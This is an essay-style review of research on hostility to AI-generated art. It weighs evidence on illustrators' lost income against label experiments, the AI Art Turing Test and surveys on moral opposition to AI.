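Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) also disputes that AI is replacing creative workers. It found that American job postings for creative professionals rose between two points six months apart. Adobe sells image generators, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A comparison of two points six months apart cannot separate a trend from seasonal hiring, and job postings mostly miss freelancers, who find work through clients and agents.

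### Longer hours and hourly pay

Stable earnings look less reassuring given the rise in working hours. A hypothetical illustrator who earned $40,000 for 1,600 hours of work in 2022 made $25 an hour. If she earned $41,000 for 1,900 hours in 2024, her annual earnings rose by 2.5%, but her hourly pay fell by 14%, to about $21.60.

A table of annual earnings would show Lena doing slightly better, but she might say that AI had cut her pay, because clients now offered less for each picture and she took more jobs to make up the difference.

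Longer hours can also be good news. If Lena had wanted more work in 2022 and then found it, she might be happy to accept a somewhat lower rate. And if earnings rose as quickly as hours, hourly pay did not fall. Makridis's estimates for earnings are too uncertain to rule out either possibility.

AI may not be responsible for the longer hours either. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, too late to affect most of that year's work, and image generators had reached the public only some months earlier. Some of the rise may reflect recovery from the pandemic, which disrupted some arts more than others.

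A lower fee for the same picture means lower hourly pay unless the illustrator can finish it faster. An illustrator who uses an AI generator to finish a cover in half the time earns more per hour even if the fee is 20% lower. But few illustrators seem to benefit in this way. Only 7% of the German respondents used AI to generate images, and 88% of the artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed never did.

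### Evidence from DeviantArt and Pixiv

Researchers can test this more directly on websites where artists post their pictures, by comparing what each artist did before and after an image generator arrived. DeviantArt, one of the largest of these sites, introduced its own generator on November 11, 2022. Artworks on the site also became training data by default.

Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* studied artists on DeviantArt who did not use AI. It used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change among digital artists with the change among people who make crafts by hand, whom the arrival of an AI generator should have affected less. Suppose both groups posted 100 works a month before the generator arrived, and afterwards the craft artists posted 95 and the digital artists 75. The fall among the craft artists would stand for whatever else was happening on the site. The expected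 figure for the digital artists would therefore also be 95, and their 75 works would be 21% below it.

Those monthly totals are invented, but Lin did find a 21% fall. It is an estimate of lost publication, not lost income. As the paper's title suggests, some artists may have kept their pictures offline to protect them from training while still selling as many as before. The photographers' association found a 46% decrease in the photos its members show on their own websites, and thinks the most likely reason is fear of scraping, the automated copying of online material.

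In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee found evidence that AI competes with human artists on Pixiv, a site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. They focused on established artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators posted significantly fewer works, while comic artists were less affected. AI was a poorer substitute for comic artists because a comic needs the same characters in the same style from panel to panel.

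Kim and colleagues report that viewers also bookmarked the illustrators' pictures less often after the launch, and a smaller audience can mean fewer sales and commissions. Uploads fell more among artists who drew characters from series that AI images had flooded, such as Pokémon. Illustrators with more exposure to AI began to draw characters from a wider range of series and to avoid tags popular for AI images.

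Competition explains this pattern better than anger about training does. If artists had uploaded less only to keep their work out of datasets, comic artists should have had much the same reason to do so, and the number of AI-generated Pokémon pictures should not have mattered. The study measures pictures and bookmarks, so it cannot show how much money anyone lost.

Comic artists may lose their advantage as generators get better at repeating a character. Corrêa de Brito notes that comic artists in the 2026 British survey had lost jobs to AI too, and that clients had hired some of them to redraw or refine its output.

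### Why the surveys and the averages can both be right

Among the British photographers, 58% had lost work to AI, yet respondents' average income rose by 10% in a year. Both can be true because a photographer can lose one client and gain a better-paying one, and a few photographers with very good years can raise the average.

Average income can even rise because the lowest earners give up. In a hypothetical town, six established illustrators earn £40,000 each and four beginners earn £10,000 each, an average of £28,000. Clients then start using AI for much of the simple work, such as small pictures for websites. Three beginners give up, the fourth still earns £10,000, and the established illustrators drop to £38,000 each. The average for the remaining seven is £34,000, an increase of 21%, although none of them earns more than before. The town's total income from illustration has fallen from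 £280,000 to £238,000.

The number of working illustrators in this town would fall from ten to seven, so a count would reveal the problem. Makridis found weaker employment growth in 2023, which is consistent with a small effect of this kind. But national figures may change slowly, since an illustrator who takes a café job to pay the rent may still describe herself as an illustrator.

Beginners are also the hardest group to reach with a survey. The German respondents had worked as illustrators for 13.4 years on average, and nearly all belonged to the association. Someone who left art school in 2024, found no clients and took another job would probably never have joined. Membership surveys can therefore miss the people whom AI kept out of the profession. They can also exaggerate losses among established artists, because those with a grievance are more likely to respond.

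Image generators have probably cost a substantial minority of illustrators some work and weakened the bargaining position of many more, so illustrators' fears for their living have a real basis. The evidence doesn't show that artists' incomes in general have collapsed.

### Whether lost work causes the hostility

Even if illustrators have lost work and pay to AI, those losses may not be why people object to AI art. Among the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 99% disliked generative AI, but only 54% said it had reduced their income. So at least 45% disliked it without saying it had reduced their income. In the British survey, 98% wanted AI companies to ask permission before training on copyrighted pictures, about twice the share who had lost work.

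Agreement is so close to unanimous that artists who have lost income give almost the same answer as those who haven't, so lost income cannot explain which artists are hostile.

Fear of future losses could still unite illustrators. Eighty-four per cent of the German illustrators regarded image generators as a threat, more than the 63% who had already felt the effects. But an artist with plenty of work might also object to how developers trained the models. One illustrator in the study by Jiang and colleagues tried Midjourney while it was still in development, then stopped on learning that it used artists' work without permission. The illustrator did not mention losing a commission.

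A better test would follow the same illustrators for several years and measure their attitudes before and after some of them lost clients. If the job threat drives the hostility, those who lost work should turn against AI more than those who did not. Comic artists on Pixiv should also be less hostile than illustrators there, because they suffered smaller losses. If the two groups are equally angry, something other than competition must account for much of the anger.

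## Experiments that change only the label: AI-made or human-made

People who have never sold a picture have no commissions to lose to image generators, so if they also think less of AI-generated art, they must have some reason other than their own lost work. Psychologists look for that reason by showing people a picture, telling some of them that a person made it and others that AI did, and asking what they think of it. Researchers have used the same method with songs.

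Researchers randomly assign people to see a picture labeled as AI-made or human-made, so neither group is likely to have harsher tastes than the other. The label effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings of the same picture. Most raters are ordinary people recruited online who have no income from art to protect.

An AI label can lower a picture's ratings for several reasons. One person might think of the missing effort, another of artists out of work and a third of AI trained on art without permission. To separate these reasons, researchers also have to measure something else, such as how long people think the picture took to make.

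### The same paintings under two labels

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed 30 AI-made paintings from the website ArtBreeder to 149 people. For each person, a program labelled about half the paintings "human-created" and the rest "AI-created". Participants scored each painting from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it, how beautiful and how profound it was, and how much money it would be worth.

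Psychologists often report such differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. With a d of 0.2, a random score from the group with the higher average is higher than a random score from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a d of 0. With a d of 0.6, it is higher about 66% of the time.

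The human label raised ratings of liking (d = 0.17), beauty (0.22), profundity (0.47) and worth (0.61). People liked the paintings labeled as AI-made almost as much as those labeled as human-made, but saw clearly less meaning and value in them. In a second experiment, with 148 people, the human label added about a quarter of a point to liking and half a point to worth.

A quarter-point preference is much milder than the anger in Calgary, where nearly 3,000 people signed a petition against one temporary post. Someone can slightly prefer human-made pictures without wanting anyone to stop making AI-generated ones. This preference may give artists who campaign against AI a sympathetic audience, but it cannot explain why they campaign.

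Researchers at Columbia University also found, in six experiments with 2,965 people, that an AI label affects how people value an image more than how they think it looks. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, and the AI label most reduced ratings of how expensive and how skilful the images were. More than 70% of these participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels. In the second experiment, no participant saw both AI and human labels. The AI label again lowered ratings of expense and skill, but it made little difference to how colourful or complex the images seemed. Among participants who saw only AI labels, 87% counted the vast majority of the images as art, so few people seem to believe that an AI-made image cannot be art at all.

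The Columbia researchers ran these two experiments in 2017 and 2018, years before image generators reached the public. Clients were not yet replacing illustrators with AI, and there was no public dispute about training it on artists' portfolios. Lost work and lack of consent therefore cannot have created the label effect, though they may have strengthened it since then.

### Effort as a clue to value

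When quality is hard to judge, people often use effort as a clue. Bellaiche and colleagues cite earlier research in which effort influenced judgements of poems, paintings and suits of armour. In a 2023 Columbia experiment, participants thought an AI-labelled painting had taken 77% less time to make than a human-labelled one, and they valued it 62% lower.

Licon's signalling theory roughly predicts this, since a picture that anyone could have made in minutes reveals little about its maker. But time and price could also be correlated because people rate AI art low on everything.

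Bellaiche and colleagues tested the role of effort more closely in their second experiment. Participants also scored how much effort they thought each painting had taken, how strongly it moved them, whether they could imagine a story behind it and how personally meaningful it was. Paintings labelled human-made scored higher on all four measures. But when the researchers compared paintings with equal scores on these measures, people no longer liked the "human" ones more. They liked the "AI" paintings slightly more, except when they had given effort the top score.

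So people may prefer paintings labelled human-made because they see more effort and feeling in them, not because they separately dislike AI. The evidence is indirect, though, because someone who likes a painting for other reasons may then assume it took a lot of work.

Bellaiche and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people judged computer-made art less harshly after watching videos of robots physically painting. The videos showed a process that looked like work, and they may also have made the machine seem more like a person.

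### The mind behind the picture

In *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art* (2023), Messingschlager and Appel argue that viewers care about the mind of whoever made a picture. They divide mind into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). On their account, an artist needs agency to develop an idea and experience to put emotion into it, so people who think AI lacks both will appreciate its pictures less.

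In one experiment, 176 Germans saw the same abstract image, generated by AI. Some read that AI had made it and others that the artist was Mika J. Baker, an invented person born in 1956. On a five-point scale, participants rated Baker higher than the AI for both experience (3.32 against 1.74) and agency (3.22 against 2.74). But they appreciated the image almost equally under both labels, at 2.54 and 2.53 out of 7.

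Messingschlager and Appel's statistical model splits this lack of difference into two opposing parts. The AI's lower score for experience was associated with a loss of 0.70 points in appreciation, and everything else about the AI label with a gain of 0.68. If both numbers describe real causes, people liked the picture less because they believed its maker felt nothing, but something else about the label, perhaps novelty, made them like it more.

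But participants rated the image before they described its maker's mind. Some may have liked the image first and credited the maker with feelings afterwards. If so, the AI's perceived lack of feelings didn't lower its ratings, and there was no loss for anything else to offset. The images may also have been too weak for a fair test, since people who give a picture 2.5 out of 7 have little reason to care who deserves the credit.

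*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) examines whether viewers' beliefs about people help explain the label's effect. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, people found the same work less creative when it was labelled as AI-made, and felt less awe as a result. The difference was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Guanzhong Du, one of the researchers, said in UBC's *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) that people preferred the work labelled as human-made, regardless of which work a person had actually made.

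Millet and colleagues conclude that AI art threatens people's belief that creativity sets humans apart, and that people protect this belief by rating the art lower. A simpler explanation that also fits is that people who believe only humans are creative will give AI a low score for creativity even if they don't feel threatened.

If people feel threatened by AI art, seeing a good example should strengthen the feeling. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) tested this on 470 Americans in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*. About a third saw a picture labelled as AI-made, a third saw a picture labelled as human-made, and the rest saw no picture. The AI label made people no more likely to say that AI threatens human identity or jobs. One picture may be too little to change a long-held view, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that people rate AI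 art lower because seeing it alarms them.

### How human art gains from the comparison

In some label experiments, including both by Bellaiche and colleagues, each person sees a mix of pictures labelled "AI" and "human" and can compare them. Researchers in Germany suspected that this explained why some earlier studies had found a label effect and others had not. In May 2023 they tested this on 952 people, chosen to represent German internet users by age, gender, education and income.

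All participants rated the same 20 images from Midjourney's public showcase. One group read that AI had generated all the images, and another read that human artists had made them. Two more groups saw ten images labeled as AI-made and ten labeled as human-made, in random order, with the labels swapped between the two groups. Participants said whether they would buy each image and how attractive it was. In the table, the scores for people who saw both labels are averages of the two mixed groups.

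| Labels the person saw | Label on the rated images | Would buy | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | AI | 3.07 | 3.91 |
| Human only | Human | 3.17 | 3.98 |
| Both | AI | 3.12 | 4.05 |
| Both | Human | 3.38 | 4.28 |

Among people who saw only one kind of label, the differences between "AI" and "human" images were too small to distinguish from chance. When people saw both labels, they rated the "human" images higher, with a d of about 0.2 on both questions. The "AI" images scored about the same whether or not people also saw "human" images, so the whole gap came from people rating "human" images higher when they had "AI" images to compare them with.

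The researchers therefore prefer to call this a bias in favour of humans rather than against AI. The Columbia experiments had already found something similar. In one, 789 people rated two paintings. They rated the second, labelled as human-made, as more creative when the first was labelled as AI-made than when both were labelled as human-made. The effect appeared again in a later experiment with a representative sample of 709 Americans, regardless of their general opinion of AI.

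This offers some comfort to artists who fear that a flood of generated pictures will make people respect human skill less. Nora, the invented portrait painter whose friends now ask which program she used, might gain standing from a comparison with AI. But her friends would have to know that she paints her portraits herself, whereas participants in the experiments see a label they have no reason to doubt.

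### Sympathy or contrast

The German researchers suggest that people rate human art higher beside AI art partly because they see that artists face competition and feel for them. If so, the threat to artists' jobs affects even people who don't work in art.

If so, the most compassionate participants should differ most in how they respond to the two labels. The researchers measured empathy as concern for people in difficulty and as the habit of seeing things from another person's point of view. They measured altruism as readiness to help and as the courage to defend one's principles. They then checked whether each of the four traits changed the label's effect on buying and on attractiveness.

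Only one of these eight tests gave a clear result. People who tend to take another's point of view were more willing to buy "human" images and less willing to buy "AI" ones, but they did not find the "human" images any more attractive by comparison. Concern for people in difficulty, the trait closest to sympathy, made no difference on either question. Even if none of the traits mattered and the tests were independent, at least one of the eight would have about a one in three chance of looking significant.

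Sympathy for artists could explain the result for buying, since buying a picture helps its maker more than admiring it does. But the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought artists were under threat. They acknowledge that people may have wondered who would receive the money for an AI picture, although this should also have affected people who saw only one kind of label.

Contrast can produce the same pattern without sympathy. A hand-knitted jumper seems more special on a rack of factory-made ones than in a shop where every jumper is hand-knitted. Similarly, the label "made by a human artist" tells people little when every picture carries it, but it sets a picture apart when others are labelled as AI-made. One possible reason the "AI" scores don't fall is that people who see only "AI" pictures already know plenty of human art to compare them with, so adding a few "human"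 pictures changes little.

Another Columbia experiment supports the contrast explanation. All 527 participants saw a painting described as a collaboration between AI and an artist called Avery Taylor, and estimated how much of the work was human. Those who had just seen a painting labelled AI-made put the human share at 54%, compared with 37% among those who had just seen one labelled human-made. Contrast with the previous painting would naturally change this estimate, but it is hard to see why pity for artists would.

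An experimenter could test whether contrast or sympathy explains the effect by replacing the AI label with "copied by a student as an exercise", because students' exercises do not threaten artists' jobs. If the pictures labelled as artists' work gained just as much beside pictures with the student label, contrast would be enough to explain the gain. If they gained nothing, sympathy would become much more plausible.

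### Label effects without a comparison

Malecki and colleagues found that people mark down a picture they believe is AI-made even when they have no other picture to compare it with, although the German result suggests they should not. Each participant saw a single Midjourney picture with a single label. Those who believed an artist had made the picture gave it 4.93 out of 7 for appreciation, and those who believed AI had made it gave it 4.32 (d = 0.47). That gap is about twice the one in the mixed German groups.

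The human label in this experiment also gave the artist's name, year of birth and college, as in Messingschlager and Appel's study, and even a short biography may make a picture more interesting. In the German experiment, people saw the same label on 20 images in a row and may have stopped noticing it, so the absence of an effect there does not show that people are indifferent to AI art until they see it next to human art.

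Malecki and colleagues also found that people who appreciated the "AI" picture more were somewhat less inclined to see AI as a threat to jobs and well-being. If fear for artists' work were behind low ratings, one might expect impressive AI pictures to worry people most. The correlation was weak, however, and people may refuse to enjoy AI pictures because they already fear AI.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis. It pools many experiments, so it gives a better idea of the typical effect than any one of them. It found that AI labels had small negative effects on emotion and liking and a moderate one on judgements of meaning, which include creativity and skill. This agrees with Bellaiche and colleagues' finding that the label affects judgements of profundity more than judgements of beauty. The meta-analysis also found a small effect on how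 people perceived basic features such as colour, but only six studies had measured it.

The results varied widely between studies. De Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art, and thinks the resistance may fade, as it did with photography. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the bias was stronger among older participants, and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. The age difference fits de Rooij's prediction, but it could also mean that people grow warier of new techniques as they get older. The experiments date from 2017 to September 2024, so they cannot show whether the later stages of the backlash changed anyone's mind.

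De Rooij also told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an artist working alone, which is rarely how people use it. The Columbia researchers told participants that the program imagined and painted pictures by itself. Jason Allen and Paul Freeman were much more involved than that. Allen wrote at least 624 prompts for his prize-winning picture, and Freeman spent weeks on a single scene in Calgary. When the researchers described a painting as a collaboration between a person and AI, participants valued it more than an AI's work and less than a human's. The usual label effect therefore probably overstates how much people would devalue the work of an artist who openly uses AI as a tool.

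### The AI Art Turing Test

Outside experiments, pictures often carry no label, and people have to guess whether a human or an AI made them. In the autumn of 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and asked readers to identify which were which. More than 11,000 people took this AI Art Turing Test, and the median participant got 60% right, when random guessing would have given 50%.

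Readers also named their favourite picture. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged whether a human or AI had made it. They called their favourite human-made 77% of the time, while others who judged the same pictures did so 55% of the time. Some readers call most pictures human-made, and some pictures look human-made to nearly everyone. After adjusting for both, the researchers found that readers were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite.

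The link between liking a picture and judging it human-made appeared for all 50 pictures, and it was as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. Fans of an AI picture called *Paris Scene* judged it human-made 96% of the time, compared with 83% for everyone else. The link was as strong among people who said they had looked for technical errors, such as misshapen hands, as among those who said they had assumed good art was human-made.

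One explanation is that people enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, as they do when an experimenter labels it human-made. Another is that they enjoy it first and then conclude that a person must have made it, because they don't expect a machine to move them. Readers of the blog named their favourite after making all their guesses, so they could have chosen it from the pictures they had already decided were human-made.

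Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at an earlier experiment in which 230 people scored each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point out of 7, a guess of "human" was 11.5 percentage points more likely. These readers gave the AI poems higher scores, 5.30 against 4.18, so treating quality as a sign of a human author made their guesses worse. Asking for the score first doesn't prove that the scores influenced the guesses, because a reader can suspect who wrote a poem while still scoring it. Both explanations may be true, and each effect would reinforce the other.

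### Whether AI art looks worse

Readers of the blog also rated AI art in general from 1 to 5. Among the 1,106 most hostile to it, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite when the pictures were unlabelled. AI had made 52% of the pictures, so people choosing at random would have picked one only slightly more often. Among readers with the highest opinion of AI art, 60% did. If the hostile readers disliked AI art because it looks worse, they should rarely have chosen it.

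When the most hostile readers' favourite was an AI picture, 80% of them believed a person had made it, compared with 56% of the most enthusiastic readers. This was even though the hostile group sorted the 50 pictures more accurately than any other group. They tended to choose AI pictures that looked human-made to everyone, and were also more likely than AI's admirers to call the same picture human-made. Altogether, 37% of the most hostile group chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it.

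AI pictures, then, do not look inferior as a class. *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students* supports this, finding that Chinese students rated AI and human oil paintings as equally creative when they did not know who had made them.

But Alexander took his AI pictures from people who make AI art, and he left out any with garbled text or malformed hands. The test is therefore weak evidence about the average generated image, and complaints about slop on social media may be accurate. The participants were also readers of one blog, who were probably more interested in AI than most people, so they don't represent the public or working artists.

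The result also doesn't make the hostile readers hypocrites. Someone who treasures a letter from a friend can stop treasuring it on learning that a stranger forged it, though the words are the same. Similarly, people who object to AI art because it lacks effort or a human mind can choose an AI picture by mistake without contradicting themselves. The result is a problem only for those who say they can see the difference, because they often couldn't.

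For the others, the test makes honest labelling more important, because they can't tell from their own enjoyment whether AI made a work. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image without knowing who had made it, then lowered their ratings after learning that it was AI's work.

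## Surveys that ask opponents what would change their minds

In the label experiments, people valued a picture less when they believed AI had made it, but few had to say why. Survey researchers can ask for reasons. They can also ask people to imagine that one problem has been solved, for example that AI has proved safe or works better than a person, and see who still objects.

### Expecting lost jobs without opposing AI art

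*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,035 Americans about image generators, conducted in December 2022, the month of the ArtStation protest. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the technology was new and 45% of respondents neither supported nor opposed its development.

| Question or statement | Support or agree | Neither | Oppose or disagree |
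|---|---|---|---|
| Development of AI art generators | 36% | 45% | 20% |
| AI images can be real art | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| AI images should be allowed to compete against human art | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| AI will steal the art styles of human artists | 47% | 33% | 21% |
| AI will take jobs from human artists | 51% | 28% | 21% |

About half expected AI to take artists' jobs, but only a fifth opposed developing it. At least 31% of respondents therefore expected job losses but did not oppose developing the technology. People objected most to AI images competing against human art. Many may have been thinking of contests like Colorado's, although "compete" could also mean competing for customers.

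Brewer and colleagues averaged the first three answers into a score for support and the last two into a score for negative beliefs. The correlation between the two scores was only −0.05, so people who expected AI to take jobs and steal styles supported AI art almost as much as everyone else did.

A habit of agreeing could hide a stronger link between worry about AI and low support for it. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and four of the five questions asked for agreement. They would agree both that AI images can be real art and that AI will take jobs, which raises both scores. People who tend to disagree would lower both. This pushes the correlation upwards. If the habit accounted for a fifth of the variation in each score, a true correlation of −0.31 would appear as −0.05.

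Even a correlation of −0.31 would mean that these beliefs account for only about a tenth of the differences in support. The survey recorded what people thought would happen to artists, but not how much they cared. A person can expect job losses without minding them much, or expect them because AI pictures seem so good.

Artists' attitudes depend more on the threat to jobs. Figures in AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (2025) imply that about 36% of artists who saw AI as a threat to the art workforce still called it a positive development, compared with about 56% of the others. The threat seems to put some artists off AI, but far from all.

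### How one artist's worry changed opinions

Before answering, most of Brewer and colleagues' respondents saw one of four real tweets, chosen at random. In one, the artist R. J. Palmer shared four AI images that looked human-made and wrote, "As an artist I am extremely concerned." On a five-point scale, support was on average 0.28 points lower among people who read this tweet than among people who saw no tweet, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving down by one point.

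Another tweet, from Suhail Doshi, the founder of an AI image company, raised support by 0.23 points. Doshi said he had spent an hour and a half adjusting his pictures and considered them real art. A New York Times tweet that gave both sides of the Colorado dispute made no clear difference.

Palmer's tweet did not mention jobs. It may have raised negative beliefs slightly, by 0.18 points, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. Since those beliefs had so little connection with support, such a small rise could hardly explain the fall in support. Readers may simply have taken an artist's concern as a sign that something was wrong. Palmer's readers did score 0.32 points higher on negative beliefs than Doshi's. (The paper's text states this contrast the wrong way round, but its table of results is clear.)

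A fourth tweet, from CNN, said that artists were furious to learn that developers had trained AI on their work. It lowered support by 0.16 points, which could be due to chance. The tweet about an artist's general worry lowered support more, but the gap between the two could also be due to chance, and they had different pictures and sources. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the consent objection persuades the public less. The effect of a single tweet might also fade within a day.

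### Opponents whom no benefit would persuade

A person who opposes AI art only because of its effects should accept it if the effects turn out to be good. Someone who would still oppose it shows consequence insensitivity.

The latest version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that between 6% and 44% of Americans in representative samples opposed AI, depending on its use. Most of these opponents were insensitive to consequences. Most also showed two other signs of moral conviction: they thought a little of the practice was as wrong as a lot of it, and they thought it was wrong everywhere, regardless of local customs. An earlier version of the study named AI art, AI companions and legal AI as the three uses for which most opponents disregarded possible risks and benefits.

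The public as a whole is therefore much easier to persuade than the most committed critics of AI art. If 44% of people opposed AI art, the top of the range, and 60% of those would not change their minds whatever the benefits, this group would make up about a quarter of the population. That would still be more than enough people to fill a petition or a comment section. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht stresses that people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud.

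It is easy to tell a researcher that you will never change your mind, so the researchers also looked at behaviour. They invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would help them. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on the earlier measure of moralisation used AI 42% less.

These people were evidently willing to give something up for their views. But the task can't show which view they were acting on. Someone who boycotts AI out of loyalty to illustrators and someone who thinks machines have no place in art would both use it less.

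People who moralised AI usually gave practical reasons when asked to explain their view. The researchers see these reasons as justifications for an earlier moral reaction, but people may have meant what they said. If a researcher treats every practical reason as an excuse, no answer can count against the theory. A fairer test would be to remove the harm a person names and check whether they still object.

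### What "beneficial" leaves out

A survey could easily misclassify Marek, the invented illustrator who lost half his income from book covers, as insensitive to consequences. He might accept that cheap covers benefit readers and publishers and still oppose image generators, so a researcher would record that no benefit could change his mind. But he objects to one consequence, the loss of illustrators' income, and might change his mind if they kept it.

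An artist who objects to unauthorised training might also stay opposed whatever the benefits, just as most people think theft is wrong even if the thief gives the money to a hospital. That is a moral conviction, but it concerns how developers built the model. If they had licensed every picture, the artist might have no complaint.

Consequence insensitivity is therefore poor evidence that people object to the art itself. More specific questions would separate the explanations. Researchers could ask opponents to suppose that no artist lost any income, and then that every artist in the training data had consented and been paid. Anyone who still objected would be objecting to something else, such as lost respect for skill or the absence of a human maker.

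Some opponents may also be unable to imagine that AI is beneficial. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each person judged whether 12 of them were risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. People who found a use acceptable and people who did not largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly agreed about which uses benefited anyone (0.20).

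When a researcher tells opponents to suppose that AI is beneficial, many have to set aside one of their main reasons for opposing it. Some may answer as if they still believed it did no good.

Eriksson and colleagues also found that people care about more than risks and benefits. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6% of the variation in how acceptable people found the uses, and adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4%. The second figure overstates how well the theory works, because the same people judged both the qualities and the acceptability. When the researchers gave equal weight to the views of supporters and opponents, the five qualities predicted 46.6%. None of the study's categories was devoted to art, but two of the added qualities, dishonesty and unnaturalness, resemble common complaints about AI pictures.

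### Letting opponents name their own conditions

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) avoided having to define "beneficial" by letting people name their own conditions. They described AI systems, including an AI lawyer, teacher and telemarketer, to 197 people and asked whether developers should build each one. People then explained their answer in their own words and completed a sentence about what would reverse it.

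The researchers sorted the reasons into two main kinds. Some people weighed costs against benefits, while others applied a rule, for example that a certain task needs a human. Those who rejected a system relied more on rules. Rejection was also associated with concern about effects on society, including job loss and overdependence on AI.

The study did not cover art, and a language model did most of the sorting, with only moderate accuracy on some categories. But it suggests that "a person should do this" and "people will lose their jobs" are often part of the same objection. For example, someone can believe that people should do the teaching partly because teachers need the work.

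Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that people find AI art harder to accept morally once they understand how the systems work. If their objection were a fixed gut reaction, an explanation should have made little difference. The consent objection could explain the change, since people who don't know that generators learn from existing pictures can't object to how developers obtained those pictures.

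### Jobs people would keep for human beings

Friis and Riley's survey of 940 occupations is a better test of the job threat. According to Downes and colleagues, each participant read short descriptions of ten occupations and said whether AI should take over the core tasks, first with its current abilities and then if it could do the job better and much more cheaply than people.

That second scenario is the worst case for workers, since their employers would have every reason to replace them. Yet the share of occupations with majority support for automation rose from 30% to 58%. Support should have fallen if participants opposed automation mainly to protect jobs, so most of the resistance that disappeared must have come from doubts about whether AI could do the work.

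The rise may look more dramatic than the change in opinion behind it. An occupation counts as soon as support passes 50%, so a shift from 45% to 55% adds as much to the total as a shift from 5% to 95%.

Friis and Riley used seven statements to find the occupations that people would protect whatever AI could do. One was that the job "should remain off-limits to machines". They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 and called automation morally repugnant only if the occupation's average was clearly above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met this standard, which was demanding because each occupation had only about 25 raters. If the raters' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average of 4.5 would still count as undecided.

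The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among the protected jobs, and says that these jobs tend to involve care, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Artists and athletes are also on the list. It matters to their audiences who is performing, even though the work does not involve looking after anyone. For example, people would rather watch a person throw a ball, even though a machine can throw it faster.

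That supports the view that people object to machine-made art itself. But the evidence is not decisive, because someone who only wanted to protect artists' pay could also agree that the job should stay off-limits. The survey also asked about replacing artists, which is a bigger step than letting them use a generator. In Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, 94–96% supported AI as a tool that helps people work.

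If all the protected occupations are among the 42% that lacked majority support for automation even in the second scenario, about 30% of occupations remain that most people would not automate but did not clearly find repugnant to automate. Concern for jobs may matter more in those occupations.

### Translators and programmers

Friis and Riley's participants would let AI replace clerks and data entry keyers, but illustrators usually spend longer learning their trade. Translators and programmers are a closer comparison, since they too spend years acquiring a skill and can take pride in it. Developers also trained language models on writing and code, mostly without asking the people who wrote it, and those models now produce finished translations and working programs.

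In everyday life, people don't seem to dislike AI translation and AI code as much as AI art. Tourists translate menus on their phones without embarrassment, and hardly anyone asks whether a person wrote the code in a banking app. This suggests that lost jobs, lost status and unauthorised training aren't enough to turn the public against AI, since translation and code raise those concerns too. Readers may feel differently about the translation of a novel, but that would fit the pattern because a novel is a work of art.

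Other factors could also explain the difference. Illustrators can protest with pictures, which spread easily online, while readers rarely notice a translator's work even when it is good. Most people have drawn pictures and know how hard it is, but few have written a program. The comparison weakens the threat to jobs and the lack of consent as explanations of public hostility, but it does not prove that people object to the art itself.

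Workers in jobs exposed to AI do have reason to worry. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

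Some people who fear losing work still use AI. In surveys by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, workers who used AI for more hours a week were more afraid of losing their jobs, and the fear was concentrated among those who used it for core tasks such as programming. AIhub reports the opposite for artists, who were less likely to see generative AI as a threat to their livelihood if they had used it.

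Programmers may learn how much of their job AI can do by using it, and may keep using it because it helps or because their employers expect them to. Many artists can refuse, as most of those in Jiang and colleagues' survey did. The artists who try it may be the ones who already felt least threatened. Many programmers who fear for their jobs still use AI, so that fear alone cannot explain why so many artists refuse to.

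### Imagining that AI made a favourite work

In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 Americans to name their favourite work of art, then to imagine learning that AI had made it with no human involvement. The works they named ranged from *The Starry Night* to *Gilmore Girls*. More than 62% said they would like the work less, 32% said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more.

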